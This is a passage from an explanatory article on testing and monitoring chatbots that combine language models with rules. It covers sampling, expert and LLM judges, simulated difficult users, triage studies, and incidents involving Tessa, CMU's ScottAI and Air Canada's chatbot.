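independent ones. With ten replies from each of 30 conversations and a correlation of 0.1, 300 replies are worth about 158. A clean sample then leaves a rate of up to about 1.9% plausible.

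Running the same test case many times adds even less. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.2 ten times on each of 50 short notes about callers to a medical telephone line to decide how urgently each caller needed care. The model was right every time on 28 notes and wrong every time on 12. The 500 runs measure its consistency well, but they are closer to 50 pieces of evidence about its accuracy than to 500.

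### What expert reviewers add

Users can usually tell when a reply is rude or off the subject, but they often can't tell when it is medically unsafe. Experts can, though their judgement doesn't replace the users' own. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), Heerschap, Foote and colleagues compared two programs that ask emergency patients about their symptoms and recommend where to seek care. Two critical-care clinicians and two non-clinicians rated how the programs communicated in 40 cases based on hospital records. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.13 for one program and −0.12 for the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The non-clinicians were healthy young graduate students, so sick or elderly patients might have disagreed with both groups.

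Experts also disagree. On a six-point scale, the two clinicians gave identical scores 68% of the time for one program and 49% for the other. They differed by three points or more in 2% of ratings and settled those differences afterwards. If 2% of replies are clearly bad and reviewers can't agree about another 2%, the estimated rate of bad replies could double depending on who decides. Written definitions with borderline examples help, and so does reporting the disputed replies separately.

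The clinicians knew which program they were rating, which may have influenced their scores. Reviewers of a hybrid system shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each reply. Al Owayyed and colleagues concealed this from the people who rated the simulated child's replies, but concealing it is harder when generated replies are noticeably longer or warmer than scripted ones.

### Simulated difficult users

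A random sample of logs may contain no confused, angry or endangered users. Developers can simulate such users with a language model, without exposing anyone to harm. In *HoosierHelp*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to test models that help people find social services in Indiana. Each simulated user had a hidden profile with a need, such as help with a utility bill, and conditions such as location and free times. The tested model had to ask about these, search a database of 3,971 services and choose the right ones.

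The table shows how often two of the seven models chose exactly the right services. Each figure is based on 48 conversations.

| How the simulated user behaved | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Answered clearly | 81% | 85% |
| Was impatient | 81% | 79% |
| Asked for something the model couldn't do | 73% | 71% |
| Rambled | 67% | 60% |
| Contradicted themselves | 19% | 42% |

Users' impatience made little difference, but most conversations failed when users contradicted themselves. Tests with only cooperative users would have missed this weakness. The contradictions were blunt, such as "Thursday morning works for me, but I cannot do Thursday morning." The user would give the correct fact if asked, but the models, which had no script, seldom asked. In a hybrid system, a rule could block the search while the dialogue state held two conflicting times, though the system would first have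 to record both.

Checking only the final answer can also hide mistakes. GPT-5.4 chose the right services in 64% of all conversations but searched with exactly the right conditions in only 39%. It sometimes dropped a condition, such as a document the user didn't have, and still found the right service. With a slightly different database, the same omission could send someone to an office that would turn them away. Testers of a hybrid system should therefore read the replies and also compare the recorded dialogue state with the simulated user's profile.

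Simulated users don't always behave like real ones. The simulated patient in Heerschap and colleagues' study gave direct answers with a median length of 13 words and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of them. Frightened people in pain are unlikely to be so clear. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) generated 38,400 conversations between models and had to discard 6.4% because of faulty user turns, most often because the model playing the user had started to behave like the chatbot. They also note that simulated users rarely point out a chatbot's mistakes, though many real users would.

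One safeguard is to repeat the test with a different model playing the user. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026) did this for a small model trained on clinical guidance to triage eye problems by telephone. It reports that the trained model recognised 69.0% of emergencies, while the comparison version recognised 9.5%. When another company's model played the caller, the figures were 71.4% and 7.1%, so the improvement didn't depend on one model's way of playing a patient.

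A failure rate from simulated users isn't an estimate of the failure rate after release, which also depends on how common each behaviour is among real users. GPT-5.4 failed with 81% of the self-contradictory users, but this adds little to the overall rate if one real user in 500 behaves that way, and much more if one in ten does. The team has to measure how common each behaviour is in its logs and weight the results accordingly.

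### Checking the model that judges

Paying people to read thousands of replies is expensive, so many teams have a language model judge them. The model also makes mistakes, which the team has to measure by comparing its judgments with people's labels before relying on the results.

Mendonça and colleagues compared several language models with professional annotators at detecting eight kinds of problem in chatbot replies, using 600 conversations in six languages. The best models came close to the annotators on false statements, but their F1 scores for missing empathy and poor common sense were below 0.4, where 1 is perfect. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, the researchers chose many of the conversations because GPT-4.1 had found a problem in them. Problems that models tend to miss are therefore probably underrepresented, which would inflate the scores.

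The pattern is similar in customer service. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and sends them to the right department. The paper's automated ratings agreed with human ratings 76–92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. An automated judge is therefore better suited to detecting a wrong price than a cheerful reply to a grieving customer.

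The same project reports guardrail accuracy of 96–98%. Accuracy is a weak measure when bad replies are rare, because a check that accepted every reply would be 98% accurate if 2% of replies were bad. The share of bad replies that the check catches is a more useful measure.

A language model used as a judge can also rank two systems correctly without identifying which conversations went wrong. In Heerschap and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 ranked two programs in the same order as clinicians did. One of the programs was based on GPT-5.2, which could have biased the ranking, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, from another company, also scored the program the clinicians preferred higher in 38 of 40 cases. Across individual cases, however, both models' scores correlated only weakly with the clinicians' scores, at about 0.2 on average. Providing a reference answer written by a clinician improved agreement on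 some questions. On whether the recommended care was appropriate, it raised GPT-5.2's correlation with the clinicians from 0.31 to 0.73.

People can correct a judge's count by reviewing some of the replies it accepted as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 generated replies and flags 400. People review all 400 and confirm that 120 are bad. They also review a random 600 of the 9,600 replies that the judge accepted, and find three bad ones. That suggests about 48 among all the accepted replies:

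120 + (3/600) × 9,600 = 168.

The estimated error rate is 1.7%, compared with 1.2% if only the flagged replies are counted. The correction is uncertain because it depends on three cases, and the number of missed replies could plausibly be from about 10 to 140. But people have read only 1,000 replies instead of 10,000, and they have learned what kinds of replies the judge tends to miss.

### Hybrids against models alone

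Three studies from 2026 compare the accuracy of a language model alone with the accuracy of a system that combines a language model with rules or a statistical model. All three concern medical triage or long structured interviews, where the correct decision is easier to define than in open conversation.

| Test | Hybrid | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handschuh and colleagues: intake with 96 questions | 100% | 52% |
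| Handschuh and colleagues: telephone triage, first version | 87% | 98% |
| Handschuh and colleagues: telephone triage, corrected version | 99% | 98% |
| Janiszewski and colleagues: telephone triage notes | 95% | 47% |
| Heerschap and colleagues: emergency records | 43% | 57% |

The intake test on the synthetic protocols described earlier is the clearest success for rules, but the hybrid led only on long protocols. On protocols with up to 48 questions, a model that reasoned step by step before answering was right in at least 58 of 60 runs. The hybrid was right in all 60, but the difference is too small to show that it was better.

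Handschuh and colleagues don't name the model behind these runs, and they did most of their measurements with a single model family. Their other tests give some idea of what a stronger model would change. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the same model was right in 10 of 30 conversations alone and in all 30 as part of the hybrid. They also tried six local models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. None was reliable enough alone, but 9 billion parameters were enough for single decisions in the hybrid. Reasoning mattered more than size for the models working alone.

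A model that reasons better would therefore probably handle longer protocols before failing, and the hybrid might no longer be more accurate for many real interviews. The hybrid would still let a company use a smaller model and trace each decision to a rule. It wouldn't necessarily save money on long interviews, since the two approaches cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions once the researchers included discounts on repeated input.

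In the telephone-triage test, the model alone was initially correct in 274 of 280 runs, and the hybrid in 243. The hybrid's score rose to 278 after the researchers corrected one fault in the component that judged callers' answers. However, the 280 runs used only 14 simulated callers, so a single misunderstood caller could account for many errors, and the researchers had seen the failures before they made the correction. The hybrid later scored 199 out of 200 with new callers, which is better evidence that the correction worked but doesn't establish that the hybrid is more accurate than the model alone.

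Janiszewski and colleagues' much larger difference comes mainly from information that the model alone didn't have. In their hybrid, GPT-5.2 selects one of 314 clinical guidelines and answers its yes/no questions from the caller's note. Code then finds the most urgent question answered yes and recommends its level of care. Without the guidelines, GPT-5.2 was right 47% of the time, and most of its errors sent people to more urgent care than they needed. When the researchers put the selected guideline's text in the prompt and let the model decide, it was right 90% of the time. Applying the guideline through code added five percentage points. The hybrid recommended care that was not urgent enough, or gave no recommendation, in 4% of cases, compared with 5% for the model with the guideline text and 10% for the model alone.

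The test also favoured the hybrid. The guidelines' publisher wrote the 566 notes, each designed to test a particular question in a guideline, and Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. On two outside collections of cases, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought those case descriptions left out too much for anyone to reach a decision without asking the caller more questions. The hybrid couldn't ask any, and it treated any unmentioned symptom as absent.

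In Heerschap and colleagues' study, the hybrid may have done worse than the language model alone because its statistical model also counted unrecorded symptoms as absent. That model set the urgency from the patient's age, medical history and a fixed list of symptoms, while the language model mainly asked questions and wrote the advice. On 10,030 hospital records, the hybrid rated 29.8% of patients as less urgent than the triage nurse had, compared with 13.1% for the language model alone. The researchers had fitted the statistical model to the same records, so it would probably do worse on new patients.

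The hybrid gave the same urgency level every time the researchers repeated a case, while the language model alone gave its most common answer in 85% of runs. But a fixed rule that leaves out relevant symptoms will make the same mistake every time. The comparison is also confounded because the language model alone was GPT-5.2, while the hybrid used the older GPT-4o for most of its text. That can't account for the whole difference in urgency levels, because the statistical model set the hybrid's levels.

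Together, the studies suggest that rules improve accuracy when they encode a sound procedure and the system can get the facts the procedure requires. When the procedure is short, giving it to the model as text may provide much of the same benefit. A fair test should therefore compare the hybrid with a model given the same written material, not just with a model without it.

### Monitoring after release

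Tests before release can't cover everything that users will say, and they describe only the version tested. After release, a team can label a fresh sample of scripted and generated replies every week. Suppose it labels 300 generated replies a week, normally finds about six bad ones (2%), and investigates if it finds 13 or more. It would have a false alarm in roughly one week in 100. If the error rate tripled to 6%, the team would notice in the first week about nine times out of ten.

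Weekly samples are much worse at detecting rare, dangerous replies. If one generated reply in 10,000 could seriously hurt someone, a team that labelled 300 a week would expect to find one about every eight months. The team also needs to read complaints, conversations in which the user disputes a reply, and conversations on high-risk subjects, where output checks and crisis scripts may have failed. These will contain a higher proportion of bad replies than a random sample, so the team can use them to find faults but not to estimate the overall error rate.

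Any change to the model, prompt, script or source documents should trigger new tests. The case of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, shows why. Researchers had written its replies in advance, and the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered it to the public. In May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to cut calories and weigh herself regularly. The charity took it offline within days.

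NPR reported that Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added generative AI to its question-and-answer feature in 2022. The head of Cass said the contract allowed the change, but the head of the charity said that nobody had told the charity and that it would not have approved. Evidence about the scripted version was of little use in judging the safety of the new one, because the scripted version had never included generated replies. A check for false statements might also have passed the advice, since eating less is ordinary weight-loss advice. The advice was dangerous because of who was likely to receive it, and an expert reviewer would have needed to know who those people were.

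### When an official source is wrong

Carnegie Mellon University's library found a different kind of fault in ScottAI, an assistant it launched in July 2025. The library's earlier chatbot used fixed menus, while ScottAI answers questions in ordinary language by searching library sources. CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) reports that a user asked in February 2026 whether the library had an audiobook streaming service. ScottAI answered yes, based on an outdated 2019 news article on the library's website, and repeated the error after the user questioned it.

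The reply would have passed a test that compared it with its source, because the article supported the claim. Reviewers have to check replies against current facts, and the system needs a record of when each page was last valid. The library has since connected ScottAI to live systems, including its catalogue, and librarians now try to make it fail with questions from their own fields. Their tests have also uncovered outdated web pages, which staff could then correct for everyone.

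The library recorded 1,414 sessions in ScottAI's first year. If a fault affects one session in 1,000, there is about a 24% chance that it never appears in that many sessions. A small service can't learn about such faults from its logs alone, so deliberately trying to make it fail is especially valuable.

### Liability without knowing the technology

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

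Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked. The tribunal noted that the airline gave no information about that, so the case isn't evidence that a language model invented the policy. A wrong or outdated scripted reply could have misled the customer in the same way.

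If a company logs each reply with the component that produced it and the source it used, it can at least trace a wrong reply to the component or source that failed, and look for other customers who received the same answer.
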